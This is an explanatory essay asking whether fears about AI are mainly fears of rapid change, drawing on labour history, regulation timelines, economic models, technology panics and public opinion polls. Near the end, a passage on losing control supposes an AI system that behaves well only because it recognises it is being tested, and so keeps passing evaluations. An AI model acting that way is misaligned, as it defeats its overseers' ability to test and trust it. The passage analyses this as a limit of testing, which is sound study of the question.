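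The slow version also causes some hardship, because employers hire nobody for 23 years. People who would have entered the occupation have to find other work, but they haven't spent years learning a trade that is about to lose its value.

### What happened to displaced workers

Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, replaced operators with dial equipment in more than half of the network. It usually converted a smaller city all at once, so most of the operators' jobs there disappeared almost immediately. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used census records to follow the women affected.

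After a city converted, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80%. These jobs had made up about 2% of young women's employment. Yet just as many young women had jobs as before, because others became typists, secretaries or waitresses. However, the estimate is not quite precise enough to rule out, by the usual statistical standards, a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs.

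Women who were already operators did worse. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working a decade later than similar women in cities that hadn't converted. Among operators of all ages who were still working, conversion raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a 1933 government report on 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 51 of them had found work, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower wages.

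The attrition example would predict this. Most operators were young and would soon have left anyway, so the job losses mainly hurt the few who had made a career of it. But the case may be too reassuring about AI. AT&T converted different cities in different years, and some older operators left the converted cities, whereas a new AI model reaches every city on the same day. The labour market also seems to have absorbed the loss less well where demand for workers was weak, as in the Depression.

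American regions that competed with Chinese factories recovered far less well. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to imports from China. The surge in imports levelled off in 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by the same economists, found that the most exposed areas still had lower employment and incomes in 2019. For every 100 factory jobs an area lost to imports, total employment fell by about 86, after allowing for population changes.

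Speed is only part of the difference between these two cases. Every city had telephone operators, whereas furniture and textile factories clustered in particular towns, whose shops and suppliers depended on them. The Chinese case also involved trade rather than automation, so production moved abroad. Still, it is good evidence that a large country can absorb a shock while the places hit hardest do not recover for a decade or more.

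Handloom weavers in Britain lost most of their pay well before they lost their jobs. Machine spinning made yarn cheap in the 1780s, and weavers, who turned yarn into cloth, enjoyed a "golden age" in the 1790s. The economic historian Robert Allen writes in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (2018) that their high earnings made it more profitable to develop a machine that could replace them. Handloom weavers in the English cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 but less than 100 by 1820, according to The Wire's *What happens to the weavers*. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machines would always benefit workers but changed his mind after seeing the weavers' pay collapse, according to MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026).

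The power loom can't fully explain that fall. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, compared with more than 200,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and too many people had taken it up. Prices fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so living standards dropped less than pay did. But the factories that later took over needed few weavers, and *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. The attrition example counts only jobs, so it misses the harm that can occur when an occupation shrinks slowly but the people who stay in it become poor.

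### Slow change hurt too

British workers generally waited a long time for the Industrial Revolution to raise their pay. Allen (2009) called this delay "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in 1845.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Rapid change did not cause the pause, since growth of 46% over 60 years is only about 0.6% a year. Allen argues that new technology increased the demand for capital, so profits rose from about 20% of national income to more than 40%, while labour's share fell from about 60% to around half. Owners reinvested much of their profit, and wages caught up once there was enough capital for the new methods. If he is right, faster investment would have helped workers more than slower invention.

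Gregory Clark's estimates of wage growth are considerably higher than these figures, though Allen finds his data unconvincing. Crafts's *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* finds that labour's share of income changed little. By his account, wages kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced, but not against the prices of what they bought. Both he and Allen find that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output.

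A slow transition can therefore do a lot of harm, because 60 years is longer than a working life. If AI caused the same pause at ten times the speed, it would last about six years. Governments could cover that gap with benefits much more easily, if they acted in time.

### Laws that arrive late

In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in technology and the changes in law and custom it requires. One of his examples was industrial accidents. By about 1870, machines were injuring many American workers, who usually had to prove in court that their employer was at fault to be compensated. Most states did not pass workers' compensation laws until after 1910. If factories had installed the same machines in ten years instead of forty, many more workers would have been hurt before the laws changed.

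Avoiding the lag by acting early is hard. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and changing it is expensive.

Faster diffusion makes the dilemma worse. Suppose researchers need five years to establish that a product is harmful, and they start when it has 5% of its eventual users. If adoption follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.1 per year, the product will have 8% of its eventual users when the researchers finish. If the growth rate is 0.5, it will have 39%.

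The European Union's AI Act is a recent example of how long a major law takes:

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on its main terms | 32 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses of AI begin to apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for companies that make general-purpose models | 51 |
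| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine those companies | 63 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release and included no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them during the negotiations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply in August 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

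This was quite quick by European standards. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took 76 months from proposal to application. But a process that takes five years can't keep up with a technology that changes substantially every year, unless legislators write rules that still make sense for products nobody has seen yet.

### The last century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could speed up technological progress tenfold while people still deliberate about as slowly as they do now. To illustrate the danger, they imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 compressed into ten years.

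If history had moved ten times as fast, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and thirty former colonies would have become independent and written constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

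If people's thinking sped up along with technology, history would run faster but turn out the same. Thinking probably would not speed up, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The Cuban missile crisis is probably a misleading example. Its deadlines came mostly from the American and Soviet governments, so faster invention would not by itself have given Kennedy less time. A more likely problem is that institutions would face too many decisions at once. Suppose a legislature can finish two major technology laws a year. It keeps up if one new technology a year needs a law, but if ten do, its backlog grows by eight every year. The same institution might therefore handle a moderate acceleration with little trouble but be overwhelmed by a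 large one.

### Young mathematicians reconsider

Research careers take years to prepare for. Someone who began a five-year doctorate in mathematics in 2023, when leading AI models struggled with arithmetic, will finish in 2028. By the autumn of 2026, AI was already solving famous open problems.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. 9% said it had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. Some respondents doubted that even a permanent job would help, and one asked what value they would bring to such a post in five or ten years.

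The survey covers a worried group at an unusual moment. Brandenberger and colleagues, who are early-career mathematicians, distributed it through colleagues and mailing lists and do not present it as rigorous research. People who were anxious about AI were probably more likely to answer. Some mathematicians had seemed calmer in July. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* drew on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, from new graduate students to prominent professors, and many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work. On the other hand, almost everyone in the survey answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds more results.

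Graduate students are in a similar position to the young women who might have become telephone operators, because they can still change direction fairly easily. If many of them leave for other work, they may be adapting sensibly, but it might be harder for mathematics to recover. One respondent's first paper grew out of simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed. AI could easily do them now, but the respondent urged mathematicians to keep giving such projects to doctoral students.

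If mathematics departments don't keep training experts, they may have too few in twenty years to understand what AI has proved, and training new ones would take a long time. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker (2026) considers it more useful to ask what needs protecting "before it gets irreversibly destroyed" than whether AI is good or bad.

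### Replacing the internet's encryption

Encryption is built into browsers, bank cards, cars and government networks, so replacing it takes years. The American standards agency NIST began looking for encryption methods that could withstand attacks by quantum computers in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024. The US government aimed to complete most of the switch by 2035.

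In December 2026 some organisations suddenly had much less time to switch to new encryption. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details and said the public faced no immediate threat and the new American standards were not affected. Both brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

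This is close to the best case for a hurried transition, because the replacement already existed. NIST had spent eight years preparing for a danger that had not yet arrived, which is one way out of the Collingridge dilemma. NIST's preparation helped here partly by luck, because it was meant for a different danger, quantum computers.

Even so, engineers who replace encryption in a hurry are more likely to make mistakes. Waiting is risky too, because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them once a way to break the encryption becomes available. Keeping the discoveries secret may not delay attackers for long, because two companies found weaknesses independently and others probably can too.

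### When is it worth slowing down?

Delay would also hurt people. A medicine that prevents 100,000 deaths a year saves a million more lives if it arrives ten years earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of progress in a decade would force people to make difficult decisions with too little time, and that governments should prepare now. They do not argue that it would be worse than the usual pace.

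AI may help institutions keep up, for example by summarising thousands of responses to a public consultation or looking for loopholes in a draft law. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent AI advisers might help significantly, though people would still have to read the advice, argue about it and vote. Some decisions will also come before the advisers are good enough. The AI Act took 63 months, including 32 to reach an agreement and 24 for companies and regulators to prepare after the law entered into force. AI could shorten the preparation period more easily than the negotiations, in which governments had to settle disagreements.

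Institutions can also move quickly without AI when people agree that something is urgent. In March 2020, Congress took about two weeks to pass a pandemic relief law worth roughly $2 trillion. But the speed caused problems. The Small Business Administration's inspector general later estimated that more than $200 billion in pandemic loans had gone to potentially fraudulent borrowers.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out when slower adoption is best. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to cause a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely it is that a disaster will ever come. An industry should adopt the technology when

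extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if stuck)

Here μ is the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster strikes if it is, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The loss if the industry is stuck includes all future damage, which grows as the technology becomes more powerful.

In their example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is 50%, so their product starts at 0.5% a year. In the most dangerous industries, damage is five times what the industry produces. The right-hand side then starts at about 1.7 times the industry's yearly output if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and about 10 times if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology should therefore spread more slowly, reaching full adoption in almost 60 years instead of about 40. Where damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement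 justifies faster adoption.

These long delays depend heavily on the assumptions. The model discounts the future by 4% a year, so little is lost by waiting when the technology improves by 3.8% a year. That wouldn't be true for a patient who needs the new medicine now. The model also works only if growth stays below 4%, so it can't be applied directly to the explosive growth that some forecasters expect.

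Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly from using it, some early adoption is worthwhile. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, that unless the danger is very serious, a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it.

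Firms that bear only part of the damage a technology causes will adopt it too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or letting other industries adopt it while keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until it has proved fairly safe. Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance, since regulators don't have to predict what will go wrong. That is reasonable for faulty legal advice, for which a court can award compensation, but it works much less well for damage that nobody can reverse or afford to pay for.

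## Are fears about AI the old fear of rapid change?

Some fears about AI are the old fear of rapid change. People have feared for more than 250 years that machines would take their jobs or make their skills worthless, and the harm from such losses depends mainly on how fast they come. But people also fear that they will become permanently dependent on AI, or that its owners will no longer need anyone else. Those fears would remain even if AI took a century to arrive. Fears of AI-made weapons and of losing control of AI systems fall in between, because extra time would help only if people used it well.

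### A recurring fear

As early as 1767, the Scottish economist Sir James Steuart expected machines to put people out of work only if employers introduced them very suddenly, according to *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015). Even then, he thought the unemployment would be temporary and the higher productivity would last.

The Luddites, who broke textile machines in England between 1811 and 1816, had more mixed motives than their reputation suggests. In Nottingham they were angrier about low wages and working practices than about mechanisation. In Lancashire the machines seem to have been a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the Yorkshire croppers, well-organised workers who finished woollen cloth by hand, clearly set out to slow the spread of machines. Many factory workers of the time complained about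 long hours and harsh discipline, which a slower spread of factories would not have fixed.

David Ricardo gave the fear a theoretical basis in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, where he said his opinions on machinery had changed considerably. He imagines a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on workers who produce food and other necessities. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine instead. He then owns the machine but has only half the usual food, and after taking his profit he has £5,500 left to pay workers. His profit can stay the same even though more than half of the workers lose their jobs.

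People who cite the chapter often leave out Ricardo's qualification that he had assumed a sudden discovery to make the principle clear. Real inventions come gradually, he wrote, and owners mostly pay for machines out of new savings rather than out of the money for wages. So he too thought the harm depended largely on speed.

John Maynard Keynes blamed the unemployment of 1930 on "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes". In 1935 Ewan Clague, who later ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, expected machines to keep displacing workers faster than industry could reabsorb them. By 1944 the war had brought American unemployment down to about 1%.

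In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". It described revolutions in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machines. The group thought cybernation would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. American unemployment was about 5% that year and fell to 3.5% by 1969.

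Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) is the purest statement of the fear of rapid change. Toffler defined future shock as the stress and disorientation people suffer from too much change in too short a time, and argued that the rate of change matters separately from its direction. Part of his evidence was a scale of life changes by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, which gave 100 points for the death of a spouse and 50 for getting married. People who collected many points in a year were more likely to fall ill.

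The scale counted welcome and unwelcome changes together. Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer separated them in *Desirable versus Undesirable Life Events* (1975) and found that distress was associated with the unwelcome events and hardly at all with the welcome ones. This is a problem for Toffler's argument, because it suggests that people suffer from bad changes rather than from change itself.

In *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005, the sociologist Hartmut Rosa makes a more careful argument, distinguishing faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of life, and arguing that they drive one another. People who feel short of time buy machines to save it, but the machines change how everyone works and communicates, so people have to hurry to keep up. Meanwhile, experience stops being a reliable guide sooner. Occupations used to pass from parent to child, later lasted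 one working life, and now may not last that long.

Rosa's account fits how many people describe their lives, but it doesn't fit the American census data, which show that the mix of occupations changed unusually slowly between 1990 and 2017. If people felt that work was changing ever faster, the cause was probably changes within their jobs, or something other than work.

Walter Russell Mead goes further and argues that a whole society can "overdose on progress". In a passage quoted by Berkowitz (2023), in *The Great Acceleration*, he gives the Russian Revolution and the Nazi rise to power as examples. The effect of rapid change is hard to isolate in either case, because Russia and Germany had also been through a disastrous war. South Korea industrialised faster than either of them, going from one of the world's poorest countries to a rich one in about forty years, and became a democracy along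 the way.

Mokyr and colleagues find that anxiety about technology has often appeared when growth was weak, as in the 1930s and the late 1970s. Some of it was a fear that progress had ended. If this anxiety were simply a reaction to fast change, it should be strongest when technology is changing fastest. It looks at least as much like a fear of hard times, which people blame on technology.

### Panic and familiarity

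In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben described how such fears repeat. One of her examples is a 1941 study that found more than half of a group of children were badly addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In her cycle, a new technology becomes popular and parents worry. Politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch, without a theory from the last panic. Before they have firm results, another technology arrives and the worry moves to it.

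Orben's complaint about such cycles is that research is too slow and disorganised to show in time whether a fear is justified, whereas other people often cite the cycles to show that the fears are foolish. In a passage reprinted in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, she urges psychologists to avoid becoming accomplices to the cycle.

Part of the fear of new technology comes from unfamiliarity. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology worry less that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* notes that early portable cameras set off a panic about privacy before people got used to them, and suggests that some worries about AI may fade in the same way.

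So far, worries about AI have not faded as more people use it. According to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Yet 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2024 and 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, but 48% of them expect it to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. They may have a practical reason to worry, since they are more likely to be looking for entry-level jobs. However, four years is a short time for a panic to fade.

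### The case for calm

Several writers at free-market and pro-innovation organisations argue that fears about AI repeat earlier fears of new technology. Basharzad cites Ricardo's chapter to show that even champions of free markets have feared machines, so he is not surprised that free-market economists signed "We Must Act Now". Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls history a helpful guide to times that feel unprecedented. City Journal's *Why We Shouldn’t Panic About AI* points out that mechanised textile mills made cloth so much cheaper that the industry came to employ far more people than before.

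The fullest version of this argument is ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*. It argues that the ideas behind AI go back to the 1930s and 1940s, and that the main recent change is in the supply of data and computing power. It also argues that there will probably be no single moment when everyone agrees that artificial general intelligence has arrived. The paper accepts that AI's risks are real, but argues that people can manage them as they managed earlier ones, by adjusting rules and practices as they go.

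ITIF also concedes that if AI is unlike any earlier technology, the good outcomes of the last two hundred years are "much less reassuring". The argument therefore depends on how similar AI is to earlier technologies. The age of the ideas behind AI doesn't settle that. Physicists discovered fission only seven years before the first atomic bomb, but the bomb would have been just as destructive if they had discovered it decades earlier.

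### How much do past false alarms prove?

Lists of false alarms usually leave out the alarms that were right. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that poisoning from leaded petrol would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be using the fuel before the public noticed. He was right, and the United States did not finish removing lead from car petrol until 1996.

Other fears were partly right. Machines did not cause permanent mass unemployment in Britain, but Ricardo had good reason to worry about the weavers, who stayed poor for decades. Some fears may also look false because people acted on them. Two years after Kodak's first camera went on sale, the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote "The Right to Privacy" (1890), partly in response to newspapers and instant photographs. American courts and legislatures built privacy law on the article, which gave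 people some protection from cameras even as they got used to them.

Even a perfect record would be short. ITIF counts about half a dozen major general-purpose technologies in modern times. Suppose that all six turned out well and that AI is a fair comparison. An old formula, due to Laplace, gives the chance that the next one turns out badly as

1 / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of good outcomes so far, and the formula assumes that every possible level of risk was equally likely before the first case. With n = 6, the chance of a bad outcome next is one in eight. That starting assumption is very pessimistic, so one in eight is not a serious estimate for AI. But six cases are weak evidence against a large risk. If each new technology had a 39% chance of ending badly, six good outcomes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

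The historical record is even weaker evidence about disasters that nobody would survive, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risks were tiny or enormous. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called this blind spot an "anthropic shadow". The record still includes near misses, such as the false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The blind spot also doesn't affect fears about jobs or politics, because people would be around to record the damage.

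A technology's good record can end even after a century, as it did with engines and horses. For more than a century after Watt patented his engine, the number of horses kept growing, partly because railways used them to carry goods to and from stations. In 1900, anyone judging from the record alone would have concluded that engines were good for horses. Then engines became small and cheap enough to power tractors, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960.

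Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* asks whether there could be a "peak human", as there was a "peak horse". Earlier machines replaced physical work, and people moved to mental work. If machines replace that too, it is less clear what work people would move to. Mokyr and colleagues made the same point in 2015. They noted that nineteenth-century machines could not reason, read or make snap decisions, and so found it "frighteningly plausible" that this time a large part of the labour market would be dislocated.

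They still thought permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely, because of comparative advantage. Even if machines were better at everything, their supply would be limited, so it would make sense to use them where their lead was greatest and leave the rest to people. This is sound, but it guarantees only that people will have something useful to do, not that anyone will pay them enough to live on. Horses also kept a comparative advantage in some tasks, but that didn't ensure their work was worth the cost of feeding them.

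A sceptic can reply that every generation has thought its own case was different. "The Triple Revolution" argued that computers had broken the link between work and income, half a century before Equitable Growth wrote that machines were replacing brains "for the first time". In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction, which had not come true by 2025, that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's workforce might be needed to meet all demand.

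That record is a good reason to ask people who say "this time is different" what is different. In 1964 they could point to very little, since computers calculated quickly but could not read a letter. By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and companies were giving agents long tasks without supervising each step. Steam engines and spreadsheets could not do research or act on their own. These differences weaken the comparison with earlier technologies, though they don't prove that the outcome will be bad. They also matter much more for some fears than for others.

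### Spreading the change over a century

We can separate fear of speed from other fears by imagining that AI brings the same changes, but over a hundred years. If a fear nearly disappears, it was mainly about speed. In this test, AI arrives more slowly, but each AI system still runs just as fast.

| Fear | What a century would solve | What would remain | Mainly about speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Dismissals in mid-career | Low pay or no work, if no new jobs replace the old | Yes, if new work appears |
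| Obsolete skills | Years of training wasted | Very little | Yes |
| Concentrated power | One company's or country's sudden lead | Rulers and owners who no longer need other people | Partly |
| Misuse for weapons | Weapons that arrive before any defence | Weapons with no good defence | Partly |
| Loss of human control | Systems released before anyone has tested them properly | Systems whose faults testing doesn't reveal | Partly |
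| Lasting dependence | Little, and it might get worse | Nearly all of it | No |

American farming comes close to a test of whether the fear of job loss is a fear of rapid change. Farm work shrank to a tiny share of employment over about ninety years, and hardly anyone now considers that a disaster for employment, although many farmers and farm labourers had a hard time. Over a century, retirements alone could empty whole occupations if employers stopped hiring early enough. But farm workers' children found jobs in factories and offices. If AI did that work too, and whatever work came after it, a slow change would spare today's workers but leave their great-grandchildren with no paid work. So the fear of being displaced in mid-career is about speed, but the fear that no paid work will be left is not.

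The fear of obsolete skills shrinks the most when change is slower. Suppose a 25-year-old finishes training just as AI begins to reduce the value of her profession at a steady rate. If the decline takes ten years, her training is worthless when she is 35. If it takes a hundred, she can retire at 65 with 60% of its value left, and younger people have plenty of warning to train for something else.

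Speed also affects how far ahead one company or country can get. If rivals always need a year to copy the leader, the leader stays ten times ahead when AI improves tenfold every year, but only about 26% ahead when AI improves tenfold every decade. With the smaller lead, rivals, courts and voters have more chance to stop the leader from using it to take control. Another part of the fear has nothing to do with a lead, and could come true over a hundred years as well as over ten. Governments and companies have always needed large numbers of people to work, fight and pay taxes, which gives those people some power over them. According to Persuasion's *AI Will Create Work, Not Decimate It*, Geoffrey Hinton worries that citizens who no longer matter economically will become invisible to democratic institutions.

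Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, with only nine countries having them eighty years after Hiroshima, and this has given governments time to negotiate treaties and build safeguards. People still have good reason to fear these weapons, because nobody has found a reliable defence. But a century might be enough to develop a reliable defence against AI-designed viruses, using better vaccines and checks on who can order dangerous DNA.

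A slower transition can also be more dangerous if it leaves people exposed for longer. If an attack becomes possible five years before the defence does, and each year in between carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 5%. If everything takes ten times as long, the gap lasts fifty years and the total risk is about 39%. Slowing down is safer only if it delays the attack more than the defence.

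The extra time might matter most for the fear of losing control of AI. Researchers could study each AI system for years before anyone built a more capable one, and governments could require proof of safety as they do for aircraft. But the time would help only if they used it, and competitors would be tempted not to. Testing also has limits, because an AI system that behaved well only because it recognised the tests could keep passing them however long the testing lasted.

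How fast AI works can matter separately from how fast it is adopted. Electronic share trading had been spreading for about forty years when, on 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The industry had adopted the technology slowly, but the staff still had very little time to find the fault.

Slow change could make dependence on AI worse. After a ten-year transition, most of the people who used to do the work without AI would still be alive and could teach others if AI failed or its owners abused their position, but after a hundred years they would all be dead. Most people already depend on electricity in this way and don't mind, partly because relying on it doesn't shape their views on how to vote or raise their children. Dependence on AI for judgement would be harder to notice and correct.

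### Harm without speed

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the most complete argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They conclude that even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system ever tries to seize power, people could still lose nearly all influence over their own societies, perhaps permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and states serve people at all. One reason is that people can vote, choose what to buy and go to court. The other is that institutions need people. A company that treats its staff too badly loses them, and a government that ruins its citizens collects less tax and has fewer soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason has mattered more than people realise, and that AI would remove it.

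Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and each decision makes sense on its own. Wages become a smaller share of income, so companies focus less on what ordinary workers want to buy. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens productive and content. If AI also replaces police officers and officials, they can no longer refuse unjust orders. Culture could also drift once AI systems write most of what people read and many people have AI companions.

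These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI could pay for lobbying and persuasive media, voters might then accept looser rules, and looser rules would let AI take over more of the economy. People who saw the danger would find it hard to hold back, because a firm or country that kept using human workers would fall behind. William Mildmay, an English writer of 1765 whom Mokyr and colleagues quote, recommended machines for the same reason. He feared they might destroy the need for labour, but he did not want other nations to outcompete Britain.

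If labour's share of national income fell from 60% to 10% over a century, it would fall by half a percentage point a year. That would be hard to tell from its ordinary ups and downs, so there might never be a moment of alarm, as with leaded petrol.

The argument is plausible, but each step could fail. Pensioners produce little and don't fight in wars, yet they are among the most powerful groups in most rich democracies because they vote. This shows that formal rights can protect people whom the economy doesn't need, at least while most other people still work. Oil states are the usual evidence for the argument, since rulers who live off oil don't have to bargain with taxpayers. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

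Norway's example suggests that the order of events matters more than their speed. People would need to secure their rights, and perhaps part ownership of AI, while governments and companies still depended on them. A slow transition would give them more time to do this but make it feel less urgent. Capable AI that served its users honestly might also help them see the problem coming, a possibility that *Gradual Disempowerment* probably gives too little weight.

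### What the public fears

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults thought it was moving too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Gottfried and colleagues found 63% and 2% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% and 2% in May.

The same people have many other worries, and pollsters ask about them separately:

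| Worry | Share of US adults | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control | About 80% | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 71%, up from 64% in 2024 | Pew, June 2026 |
| AI will make personal information less secure | 71% | Pew, February 2026 |

None of these surveys measures how much of the worry is about speed. Someone who answers "too fast" may want more time to adjust, or may be using the answer to object to where AI is going. The AP-NORC results suggest that answers about pace don't simply reflect other worries about AI. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call AI's development too fast (76% to 54%), but similar shares of both parties wanted priority given to human control and protecting workers.

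The speed of change seems to matter to some people's fears about AI but not to others'. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but added that "the speed doesn't really bother me", according to its story in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, feared losing his job to self-driving lorries. If they took twenty years to arrive, he would probably have retired by then.

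The best evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), which asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think. Another 18% mentioned false information, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other misuse. Pew did not report speed as a separate category, though answers in other categories could involve it. For example, one man in his sixties, whom Pew quoted on control, expected society to be too slow to regulate such a rapidly advancing technology.

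By the century test, a slower transition would do little to address the most common of these reasons. Other surveys have found similar worries. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 64% that it would make it too hard to say what is human. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. People who object to AI making parole decisions would presumably still object in a hundred years.

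CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans feared AI would harm people on its own, and even more feared that people would use it to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, however, and more wanted to slow it down. A slowdown may appeal even to people whose fears are not about speed, because it sounds like a compromise between stopping AI and letting it go ahead. Pollsters could test whether speed affects people's fears by telling half of their respondents that AI will change most jobs within ten years and the other half that it will take a hundred, then asking both how worried they are.
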